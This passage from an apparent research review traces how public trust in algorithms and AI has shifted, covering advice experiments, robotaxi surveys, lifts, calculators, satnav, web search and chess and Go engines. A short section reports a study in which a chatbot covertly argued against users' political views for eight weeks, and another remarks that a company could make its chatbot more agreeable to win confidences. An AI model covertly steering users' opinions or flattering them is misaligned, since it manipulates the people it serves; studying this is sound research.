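The two upward trends are also not fully independent, because both teams searched the same literature and probably included many of the same experiments. Aversion still probably declined modestly up to about 2023, particularly in judgments of competence, but the speed of the decline is unknown.

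### Newer experiments and repeats of older ones

The cleanest test of whether attitudes have changed would be to repeat an old experiment on a new group of people, with the same task, instructions and payments. Exact repeats of the classic aversion and appreciation experiments appear to be rare. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a 2025 repeat of an older experiment on automated decisions. The repeat confirmed that explaining a decision increases trust, but the experiment was not designed to test whether people prefer humans.

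Some newer experiments come close to the old designs. Don Moore, who co-wrote the 2019 appreciation paper, supervised Zhang's *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023), in which 118 students answered multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, saw advice from a GPT model, and could then revise their answers. Some were told that the advice came from an "AI chatbot" and others that it came from a human "expert", and the label made no significant difference to the weight they gave it. In the 2019 paper, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's, but those other people were not described as experts, so Zhang's result doesn't show that appreciation has faded.

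Participants in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) learned that a human's recommendations and an algorithm's were equally accurate on average, but they chose the algorithm's 66% of the time. Antoniou likewise found no aversion to algorithms when people evaluated answers to economic questions.

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (2025) reported two experiments in which participants did not avoid the AI's judgment, even though older studies had found some of the strongest resistance in criminal justice. The human judge and the AI disagreed about the case, which is unusual and may explain why the result differs from earlier ones.

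Some recent work still finds aversion to algorithms. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) analysed how quickly people decided whether to accept advice about possible fractures. In two experiments, response times suggested that people were more cautious with an algorithm's advice than with a human's. In the second, they also agreed with the human more often than with the algorithm when there was no fracture.

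Not all newer studies have found that people rate AI's competence as highly as a human's. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (2023) found that people rated an AI adviser as less competent than a human one but did not rate its advice lower. People may therefore judge AI more harshly when a survey asks whether it is a competent adviser than when they evaluate its actual advice.

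## How use, errors and accidents change trust

Most surveys and experiments on trust in algorithms don't follow the same people over time. A few have, and they suggest that people's trust in a machine depends mostly on how well it has performed for them, and that they can forgive one bad mistake if good advice follows. Few people have first-hand experience of driverless cars to judge by, and public fear of them has risen and fallen sharply.

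### Repeated errors and single errors

Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that seeing an algorithm err made people less willing to use it, but their participants made only one choice afterwards. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, ran two studies in which 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days, with advice from either a human or an algorithm. Throughout the 18 days, people used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human.

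The penalty for inaccurate algorithms was strong at first and faded along a roughly logarithmic curve. On such a curve, the drop from day 1 to day 2 is as large as the drop from day 8 to day 16.

This fading doesn't necessarily mean people forgave the algorithms. Chacon and colleagues conclude that people changed how they used advice most in the first days and then settled, so inaccurate algorithms were more likely than equally inaccurate humans to end up with a bad reputation.

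People may be more forgiving when an algorithm errs once and then does well. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, analysed the choices of 87 people who played the manager of a flood-protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast a river's level, saw advice, revised their forecast and learned the true level. They lost money for every centimetre of error. The first piece of advice was so wrong that following it cost 30% of a participant's starting funds, but the other nine were good. The researchers gave everyone the same advice, but told 42 people it came from an algorithm and 45 that it came from a human expert.

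Immediately after the bad advice, the researchers found no sign that people punished the algorithm more than the expert. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight of advice rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.57. Controlling for participants' initial expectations raised the estimate to 0.32, and the interval just excluded zero. Participants could see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have reassured them that the first mistake was unusual.

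The two results are compatible because Chacon and colleagues found the penalty for inaccurate advisers, while the flood adviser was reliable after its first mistake. Participants in the 2015 experiment had no chance to return to the model after seeing it do well, so the experiment may overstate how long aversion lasts when people use an algorithm every day.

People can also learn from experience to trust the wrong adviser. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people, most of whom chose repeatedly between lotteries without knowing the odds. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, favoured options that paid better most of the time, even though such options can pay less on average. This often overturned their initial preference for one kind of adviser.

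Suppose an adviser's choices earn $1 more than the alternative nine times out of ten, and lose $20 the tenth time. Someone who follows this adviser for a few days will probably come to trust it, although it loses them an average of $11 in every ten choices. An AI system whose failures are rare but serious could gain its supervisors' trust in the same way.

The lottery players' learning also depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was right more often. People who can't tell may learn little from experience, as Jones and colleagues found when they withheld feedback on a chatbot's answers.

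### A month of conversations with a chatbot

Chatbots rarely give users a score to judge them by, but using them can still change what people want from them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day experiment, conducted with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the experiment, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human. The table shows the results for the 981 people in the final analysis.

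| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

If participants had warmed to AI because of something in the news, or because the researchers asked the same question twice, the non-personal group should have warmed to it too. The content of the conversations therefore probably caused the change.

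Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how using a chatbot for a month compares with not using one. It also can't show whether participants later took their problems to an AI rather than a friend, because the researchers recorded only stated preferences.

The groups may also not have been fully comparable. Before the conversations began, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group, a bigger gap than random assignment would usually produce. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final analysis, and different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues controlled for participants' initial preferences and still found a clear difference between the groups, but that adjustment can't fully correct for uneven dropout.

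The same paper reports two shorter experiments that did include a human alternative. Participants spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience by text with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger.

Most of the gap between the two groups' preference for AI came from the people who talked to a human. The share of them preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among those who talked to the AI, about 68% had wanted an AI partner beforehand, and that share barely changed. A pleasant conversation with a person apparently changed preferences more than one with a machine, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that talking to AI makes people want more of it.

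Qin and colleagues found that people resist AI, however capable, where they want personal treatment. The month-long experiment suggests that this resistance can soften with use, at least for conversation. But the people who spent the month discussing impersonal topics with AI became no more willing to discuss personal ones with it. If that is typical, years of using AI for spreadsheets and recipes might do little to make people accept it as a counsellor or a judge.

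### Fear of driverless cars

Most people judge driverless cars only by reputation. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reported a February 2026 Pew survey in which 71% of US adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one.

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has asked Americans for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Fortune (2017) reported that 78% said yes in early 2017. The share fell to 63% by the end of that year. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported in May that the share had risen to 73%. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* described a 2019 survey in which the share was still 71%, and AAA blamed high-profile accidents.

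That sequence suggests that a fatal crash can raise fear for a year or more, but other changes in the series are harder to link to crashes. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017 without any obvious cause. It rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, although no single crash stood out as the Uber one had. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise lost its permit to carry passengers there without a driver. The next AAA survey found slightly less fear, at 66%. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported that the share was 61% by January 2025.

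The jump in 2023 may partly reflect confusion between driverless cars and systems that assist a driver. Press coverage of the 2023 survey focused on Tesla's Autopilot, which requires the driver to stay alert. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. People who believe that may see Autopilot crashes as failures of driverless technology.

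A separate set of yearly surveys, which repeated the same questions, shows a more negative long-run trend. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers licensed drivers who had at least some familiarity with vehicle automation. Between 2019 and 2025, they became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. They also came to prefer technology that assists a driver, and to trust it more. Their growing acceptance of some kinds of automation makes a broad dislike of machines a less likely explanation for their reaction to robotaxis.

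More recent surveys suggest that attitudes have changed little or improved slightly. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a public confidence index of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so people learned more about the technology without becoming more confident in it. YouGov found a larger change. The share of Americans enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars rose from 25% in September 2025 (*Driverless Cars*, 2025) to 32% the following May (*Driverless Cars*, 2026).

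### Riders and robotaxi cities

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40% of past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 US adults for *America meets the self-driving car* and found that 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others.

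Much of this gap probably existed before the riders took their first trip. Someone who is terrified of robotaxis is unlikely to hail one, and riders differ from other people in other ways, such as education. Batur and Pendyala found that 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 3% of people with some college education or an associate degree.

A better comparison leaves out riders, since they chose to take a ride. In 2024, JD Power found that confidence in driverless vehicles was 34% among people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had never ridden in one, and 20% among the general population. Many of these non-riders had presumably seen the cars pass without incident. Kothari (2026) reported in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that 52% of people in areas served by Waymo robotaxis thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere.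 In the same survey, 30% of parents in Waymo's areas said they would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% of other parents.

Even these comparisons may exaggerate the effect of exposure, because robotaxi companies started in large cities, where people were probably already more receptive. YouGov found that 40% of city residents supported driverless taxis, compared with 29% of suburban and 24% of rural residents. Most residents of Los Angeles County remained sceptical of the cars' safety although Waymo operates there, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). A stronger test would survey the same residents before and after robotaxis arrive.

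Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and as many wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want both as people who had not, even though they were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. Greater trust in a machine therefore need not reduce people's stated support for oversight. These answers do not show whether a comfortable passenger would notice in time that something had gone wrong.

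Willingness to use a service can also grow while its reputation suffers. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Similarly, Americans' use of AI in general increased as they came to like it less.

### Whether AI could change people's opinion of AI

Chatbots could also influence attitudes to AI by arguing about it, but the most relevant experiment concerned economic policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

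The result suggests that a slight slant in everyday answers is a weak way to change political opinions. The difference doesn't prove that openness makes a chatbot more persuasive, because a conversation devoted to persuasion can concentrate on one policy, whereas the covert chatbot could address a policy only when the subject came up.

A chatbot's arguments might affect opinions about AI differently from opinions about economic policy. Users might discount its praise of AI as they would a salesperson's praise of a car. But a chatbot that argues well for AI's abilities also demonstrates some of them, whereas arguing well for an economic policy doesn't demonstrate that the policy works.

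Chatbots may make people more willing to confide in AI by validating their feelings, without arguing for it. In Shi and colleagues' month-long experiment, participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI for personal conversations at the end, even after the researchers controlled for initial preferences. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with roughly double the odds of choosing AI. This is a correlation, and it may have arisen because people who were already warming to the chatbot confided in it more and so received more validation. If validation did cause some of the shift, a company could make people more willing to confide in its chatbot by making it more agreeable, without improving its advice.

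## How everyday automated tools came to be trusted by default

Nearly everyone uses automated tools that earlier generations distrusted or did without, such as lifts that schedule their own stops, calculators, satnavs that pick routes and search engines that rank web pages. Hardly anyone now thinks of these tools as algorithms giving advice.

People typically come to trust a tool by default in five steps. First, they watch it closely while it is new. Second, it builds a record of working well. Third, it becomes the normal way to make a decision in some setting. Fourth, the human alternative becomes less available. Finally, people no longer notice that the tool is making a judgment.

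The evidence for this sequence is uneven. Studies by Chacon, Leffrang and their colleagues are consistent with its early part, because people adjusted most in their first days with an adviser and put more weight on an algorithm as it gave good advice after a bad start. One pair of experiments has directly tested the effect of convention.

Only the historical record can show whether the human alternative to an automated tool shrinks, and that alternative rarely disappears. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) describes work by the economist James Bessen, who found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, that of lift operator.

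The final step is the hardest to study because people can't report what they don't notice, so researchers have rigged calculators and search results to see who spots the errors. Institutions can stop noticing too. Some courts, for example, have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise.

### What changes when an algorithm is the convention

Most experiments on algorithm aversion present the human as the normal choice and the algorithm as the new alternative. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked whether people would judge an algorithm's mistakes less harshly if these roles were reversed.

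In Study 1, 594 US adults read about a fictional college that was reviewing how it screened applicants. Half read that human admissions officers conventionally did the screening, and half that algorithms did. The conventional method had been in place for ten years, 85% of the industry used it, and the system depended on it. Participants then read about a test in which either a human or an algorithm reviewed 100 old applications to identify the 30 students who had failed to graduate. In both versions, 16 of the 30 were missed.

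In Study 2, 605 other people read a similar story about a factory, where a human or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. In both studies, participants rated how serious the mistake was and how much it concerned them, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. Participants also said whether to keep the conventional method and whether to use humans or algorithms in future.

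| | Humans are the convention: algorithm errs | Humans are the convention: human errs | Algorithms are the convention: algorithm errs | Algorithms are the convention: human errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions: severity and concern (1–6) | 5.01 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.60 |
| Admissions: preference for keeping the one that erred (1–6) | 1.86 | 3.62 | 3.03 | 2.48 |
| Admissions: recommend the one that erred for future use | 10.8% | 55.5% | 19.3% | 18.0% |
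| Loudspeakers: severity and concern (1–6) | 5.36 | 4.68 | 5.16 | 4.93 |
| Loudspeakers: preference for keeping the one that erred (1–6) | 1.59 | 3.54 | 2.77 | 1.88 |
| Loudspeakers: recommend the one that erred for future use | 6.0% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 7.2% |

When it was conventional for humans to make admissions decisions, participants judged the algorithm's errors 0.78 points more harshly than identical human errors. When it was conventional to use algorithms, the gap was 0.31 points. In the loudspeaker study, the gap shrank from 0.69 to 0.23.

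Tariq described this work for general readers in The Week's *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* (2025). The title only partly fits the admissions result. Making algorithms the convention lowered the score for the algorithm's errors by 0.10 and raised the score for human errors by 0.37, so the gap narrowed mainly because people became harsher towards humans. In the loudspeaker study, the two changes were about equal.

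Convention had a stronger effect on what people recommended. When humans were the convention, 55.5% of participants who saw a human make admissions errors still recommended humans for the future, while only 10.8% of those who saw an algorithm err recommended algorithms. When algorithms were the convention, the two shares were almost equal. In the loudspeaker study, people were about four times as likely to stick with an erring algorithm as with an erring human.

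Tariq and colleagues conclude that convention can completely offset algorithm aversion in choices about the future. But the table also shows that, after errors, people stood by humans who were the convention more often than algorithms that were. In admissions, 55.5% of people stood by humans after a conventional human erred. When a conventional algorithm made the same errors, 19.3% stood by algorithms and the rest wanted humans instead. The loudspeaker figures were closer, at 48.3% for humans and 30.7% for algorithms. Some aversion to algorithms seems to remain even when they are the normal choice.

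Favouring the convention can also be sensible. Participants never learned how well the untested method performed, a method that most of an industry has used for ten years is probably not terrible, and replacing it would cost money. The researchers presented long use, popularity and dependence together, so their results can't show which mattered most.

Both studies also used invented scenarios, and reading a paragraph about a convention is very different from living with one. Neither measured whether people check an algorithm less carefully when its use is conventional.

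### Lifts without operators

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* traces lifts that passengers could run themselves to the 1890s, when they appeared in private homes and then small apartment buildings. Many passengers disliked them. For *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Henn (2015) spoke to the lift historian Lee Gray, who described people stepping in, seeing no operator and stepping out again to look for one. Henn reports that the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with automatic lifts.

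Fear explains only part of that delay, because the early machines were also limited, as Gray describes in a later instalment of the Elevator World history. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, the lift answered one call at a time, and it stopped level with the floor reliably only at low speeds. A busy office building could hardly have used one. Engineers solved the levelling problem in the early 1920s, and by 1925 a team at the manufacturer Otis had designed a system that could collect several passengers on one trip.

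Owners had a financial reason to want automatic lifts. Gray cites a 1927 estimate that running two lifts around the clock took four operators and cost about $4,000 a year. Otis advertised its push-button lifts as "safer and surer than human hands and heads". Some buildings employed an operator at rush hour and switched to automatic control when traffic was light.

In 1945, New York's lift operators went on strike. According to Henn, the strike kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. The industry responded with advertisements showing children and grandmothers riding alone. It also fitted lifts with a large red stop button and a recorded voice that told passengers what to do.

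People did not immediately trust the new automatic lifts. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 New Yorker article reporting that many new buildings had automatic lifts but would keep operators until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. By then, operators were there partly to reassure passengers. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* likewise says that they gave passengers confidence in the advancing technology.

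Lift operators were still common in the United States half a century after the first automatic lifts. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 87,000 of them in 1940 and 97,000 in 1950. The number then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970.

By the time passengers rode without operators, lifts had safeguards that worked even if nobody was paying attention. In *The Evolution of Elevators*, Nichols describes the brake that Elisha Otis invented in 1852, which stops a lift if its rope fails. According to a timeline in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, the manufacturers' first model code dates from 1917, the first safety code dates from 1921, and engineers in the 1920s invented interlocks, which prevent a lift from moving with its doors open.

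Passengers now rely on automatic lifts almost completely. They have lost little by it, because most never knew how to operate a lift themselves and they can easily tell when one stops at the wrong floor.

### Pocket calculators

When calculators became cheap in the 1970s, few people doubted that they could add correctly. The main objection, shared by many parents and teachers, was that pupils who used them would never learn arithmetic.

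Schools gradually came to accept calculators. In 1980, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main American association in the field, recommended that schools make full use of them. Dion and colleagues (2001) surveyed 4,568 US high schools and found that 99.9% required or allowed calculators in college-preparatory classes.

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested how far people defer to calculators by giving students an on-screen calculator programmed to get some sums wrong. They counted students as suspicious of the calculator if they entered the sum again or gave the correct answer instead of the one displayed.

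In the first experiment, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two questions. One was 1994 minus 1942, presented either as plain subtraction or as the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The calculator displayed 60 instead of 52, and 21% of those who used it became suspicious. The other question asked students to divide a tuition bill of $6,766 by 12, and only 7% became suspicious. When the researchers invited feedback at the end, four of the 120 students with the rigged calculator said they had suspected it.

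The second experiment made the errors larger by adding 120% to the answers. The grandmother's age now came out as 114, and 61% of calculator users became suspicious. Only 15% became suspicious on the division question, although the calculator's answer of about $1,240 per credit hour implied a total bill of almost $15,000. In a third experiment, a chance to win a gift card for good performance did not make students more suspicious.

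Students with stronger number skills noticed more errors, and in the two later experiments, so did students who were given the sums as everyday problems. Both groups probably had a better idea of what a sensible answer would look like. Even students who became suspicious kept using the calculator about as often as the others.

It is hard to blame people for accepting a calculator's wrong answers. The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you?* argues that people can't stop to decide whether to trust every tool, and that nothing serious depended on the answers in this case. Real calculators almost never make arithmetic errors, but their users do make mistakes, such as mistyping a number or choosing the wrong calculation, and they won't catch those either if they don't check the answer.

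A calculator can prevent one kind of error without preventing another. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review, describes a study in which students who used calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. A replication found no significant differences, so it is uncertain whether calculators increase conceptual errors.

Controlled studies also offer little evidence of the feared collapse in arithmetic. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade, when children are about nine and still learning the basics. LaCour and colleagues found that about 15% of their university students did not know how to work out 15% of 21. But calculators are now so widespread that researchers cannot compare these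 students with a similar group who grew up without them.

### Satellite navigation

Satnav seems to have met less resistance than lifts or calculators. It replaced a paper map or a passenger's directions, and drivers could ignore it. Early researchers worried mainly that the screens would distract drivers. Use grew quickly once smartphones included navigation. *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* reports that navigation apps had more than 300 million monthly users in China by early 2019.

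Some drivers have followed satnavs into obvious danger. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collected English-language news reports, published since 2010, of 158 serious incidents. One tourist drove across a beach into the Atlantic, and someone heading for a nearby railway station in Belgium ended up in Croatia. Single-vehicle crashes were the most common incident, followed by drivers getting stranded. In more than 24% of cases, part of the cause was missing information in the system about the road, such as its surface.

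These reports can't show how often satnavs cause accidents, because newspapers prefer strange stories and nobody counts the journeys that go well. Less dramatic cases may be more typical. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes cars and delivery trucks that repeatedly get stuck on a steep gravel road closed to vehicles, because their drivers follow the satnav instead of the signs.

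Most people seem to use satnav selectively. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) questioned 249 people, mostly students, for *How is GPS used?* and found that they used satnav less in places they knew well. They most often used it to check traffic and journey times, which they couldn't know from memory, however well they knew the streets. The answers were self-reported, but they did not vary with a measure of how much each person tried to make a good impression.

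Researchers disagree about whether satnav weakens people's sense of direction. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues) reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. People who used GPS more tended to know less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and to report a worse sense of direction (−0.25). The first correlation means that GPS use accounts for about 3% of the differences in how well people know their surroundings. GPS use had no clear relationship with the ability to find a route.

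The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. Experiments that assign people to use it avoid this problem, but their results conflict. Miola and colleagues report that two such experiments found GPS users learned their surroundings less well, two found they learned them better on at least some measures, and two found no difference. They judged 69% of all the studies they reviewed to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

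Topete and colleagues describe one of the negative experiments, in which people who walked with a GPS device later drew worse maps of the area and pointed less accurately to landmarks than people who had used other aids. One possible explanation is that people who only have to follow the next instruction pay little attention to how the streets fit together.

That finding concerns what people learn on a single walk, and it is harder to show that using GPS causes a lasting loss of ability. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and retested only 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime relied less on spatial memory in a maze task. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) found no link between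 reliance on GPS and navigation performance. The evidence suggests that people learn less about a place when GPS guides them through it, but there is only weak evidence of permanent damage. Researchers have raised a similar concern about pilots who seldom fly by hand.

### Web search

In the early years of the web, people did much of the sorting of websites. Yahoo began in 1994 as a directory in which editors filed sites by subject. The web soon grew too large for editors to cover, and automated ranking became the normal way to find a page. Yahoo closed its directory at the end of 2014.

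People using search engines give a lot of weight to rank. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they looked for answers with Google. For some students, the researchers secretly swapped the first two results or reversed the order of the whole page. Students still tended to click on links near the top, even when the summaries there were less relevant. Those given worse rankings apparently sensed that something was wrong, since they examined the results more carefully, but they found the right answer less often.

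Search rankings can affect opinions as well as clicks. In *The search engine manipulation effect*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Search results that favoured one candidate shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it. Outside an experiment, voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, so the effect on a real election would probably be smaller.

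Search may also change what people bother to remember. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) found that people were worse at remembering facts they had typed if they expected the computer to save them. This could be a sensible way to save effort rather than a lost skill, provided the facts are easy to find again and the source is reliable.

People using a search engine can rarely tell when a ranking is bad, because they don't see what a better one would have put first. Outside investigators can find out, but it takes them a long time. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google in 2010 and fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, which millions of people had used in the meantime.

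### When deference was safe

The four tools differ in how much they do, how quickly users discover an error and who else checks them. General AI assistants are in the last row of the table.

| Tool | Task | How users discover an error | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Carry people to the floor they choose | The doors open at the wrong floor | Safety codes and built-in brakes and interlocks |
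| Calculator | Do the arithmetic entered | The answer looks wrong to someone who can estimate it | Few, but any other calculator can confirm an answer |
| Satnav | Choose a route | The road looks wrong, sometimes too late | Road signs and traffic law |
| Web search | Rank pages | Usually they don't | Competition law, often years later |
| General AI assistant | Almost anything people can ask in words | Depends on the task | Depends on the task and the country |

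Lifts meet all the conditions for safe deference. Calculators do a narrow job extremely well, which makes up for people rarely checking them. Deferring to satnavs is mostly harmless because drivers can still look at the road, and the worst incidents happened when they didn't. Search is the least reassuring of the four because ranking pages involves judgments about what is relevant and trustworthy, and users have little chance of noticing when those judgments are poor.

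AI assistants meet the conditions for some tasks and not for others. A user knows at once if a program written by an assistant crashes, but may not find out that its summary of a contract omitted an important clause until there is a dispute. Regulators can set standards for particular uses, such as medical advice, but no inspector can test an assistant on everything people might ask it the way one can test a lift's brakes.

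An assistant's record is also harder to interpret than a calculator's, because companies regularly replace the model behind an assistant. And good performance at one task is only limited evidence about another. Tariq and colleagues point out that someone who is used to AI for navigation may still resist it as a writing assistant or companion. That reluctance could protect people from trusting an assistant with tasks where it has not been shown to be reliable. The month-long ChatGPT experiment by Shi and colleagues also suggested that acceptance doesn't automatically spread from one use to another.

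Once an assistant becomes the usual tool for a task, though, its users may be less able to catch errors than the students with the rigged calculator. Those students could have estimated the answers, and many still failed to notice absurd ones. People often consult an assistant because they don't know the subject, so they may have no rough answer to compare with the one it gives.

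## Chess and Go players facing machines that outplay them

Chess and Go professionals have worked for years with programs that choose better moves than they do. Their experience tests whether people accept machine judgment once machines are plainly superior. Professionals largely have accepted it, and most now treat a program's evaluation of a move as close to final. Yet the strongest Go programs also make certain mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

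### How large the gap is

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 (magazine of UNIST, a South Korean university). Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go, in which players place stones on a board to surround territory, because it has far more possible positions. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the program's 37th move in the second game, which commentators almost unanimously said no human would play. DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

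Lee won the fourth game. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses, according to Fortune (2016). *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, describes Lee's win as the last time a human beat AI in a formal match on even terms.

Chess players measure differences in strength with Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts the weaker player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

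expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 points a game. A player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09. At 800 points below, it is 1/101, or about 0.01, which means about one win or two draws in every hundred games.

Rating lists put the best chess engines (programs that play the game) roughly 800 points above the best humans, but that figure is less reliable than it looks because engines and humans are rated separately, each on games against their own kind. The rating formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between humans and engines can connect the two scales, and top players rarely play such games now.

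In June 2005, Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, lost five games to a chess machine called Hydra and drew one, according to *The Year 2005 in Review*. The Elo rating formula predicts that result, half a point from six games, for a player rated about 420 points below the opponent. Six games are too few to estimate the gap precisely, and engines have improved enormously since.

Go has a more direct measure, because the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a two-stone head start. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts the value of that start at about 17 points of territory. Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during its opponent's turns.

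Shin Jin-seo lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that most experts had expected him to lose the match and would have counted one win as a success. The headline of a Korean report, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신* (김, 2026), quotes him as saying that he had not beaten AI but was sure he had narrowed the gap.

The best human player needed a large head start and far more time to win two games out of three against a program running on four ordinary graphics cards. Lee Sedol has fared worse. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, he recalls losing to AI even with a two-stone head start, and barely winning a game in which the program had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time.

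### What human partners added to chess engines

For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with an engine could still beat an engine working alone. In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first match in which both players could consult a chess program during the games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*.

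The best-known evidence comes from a 2005 "freestyle" tournament, in which teams could use any mixture of people and computers. About 50 teams from 20 countries entered the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines went out before the quarter-finals. Hydra heavily defeated Adams in the same month.

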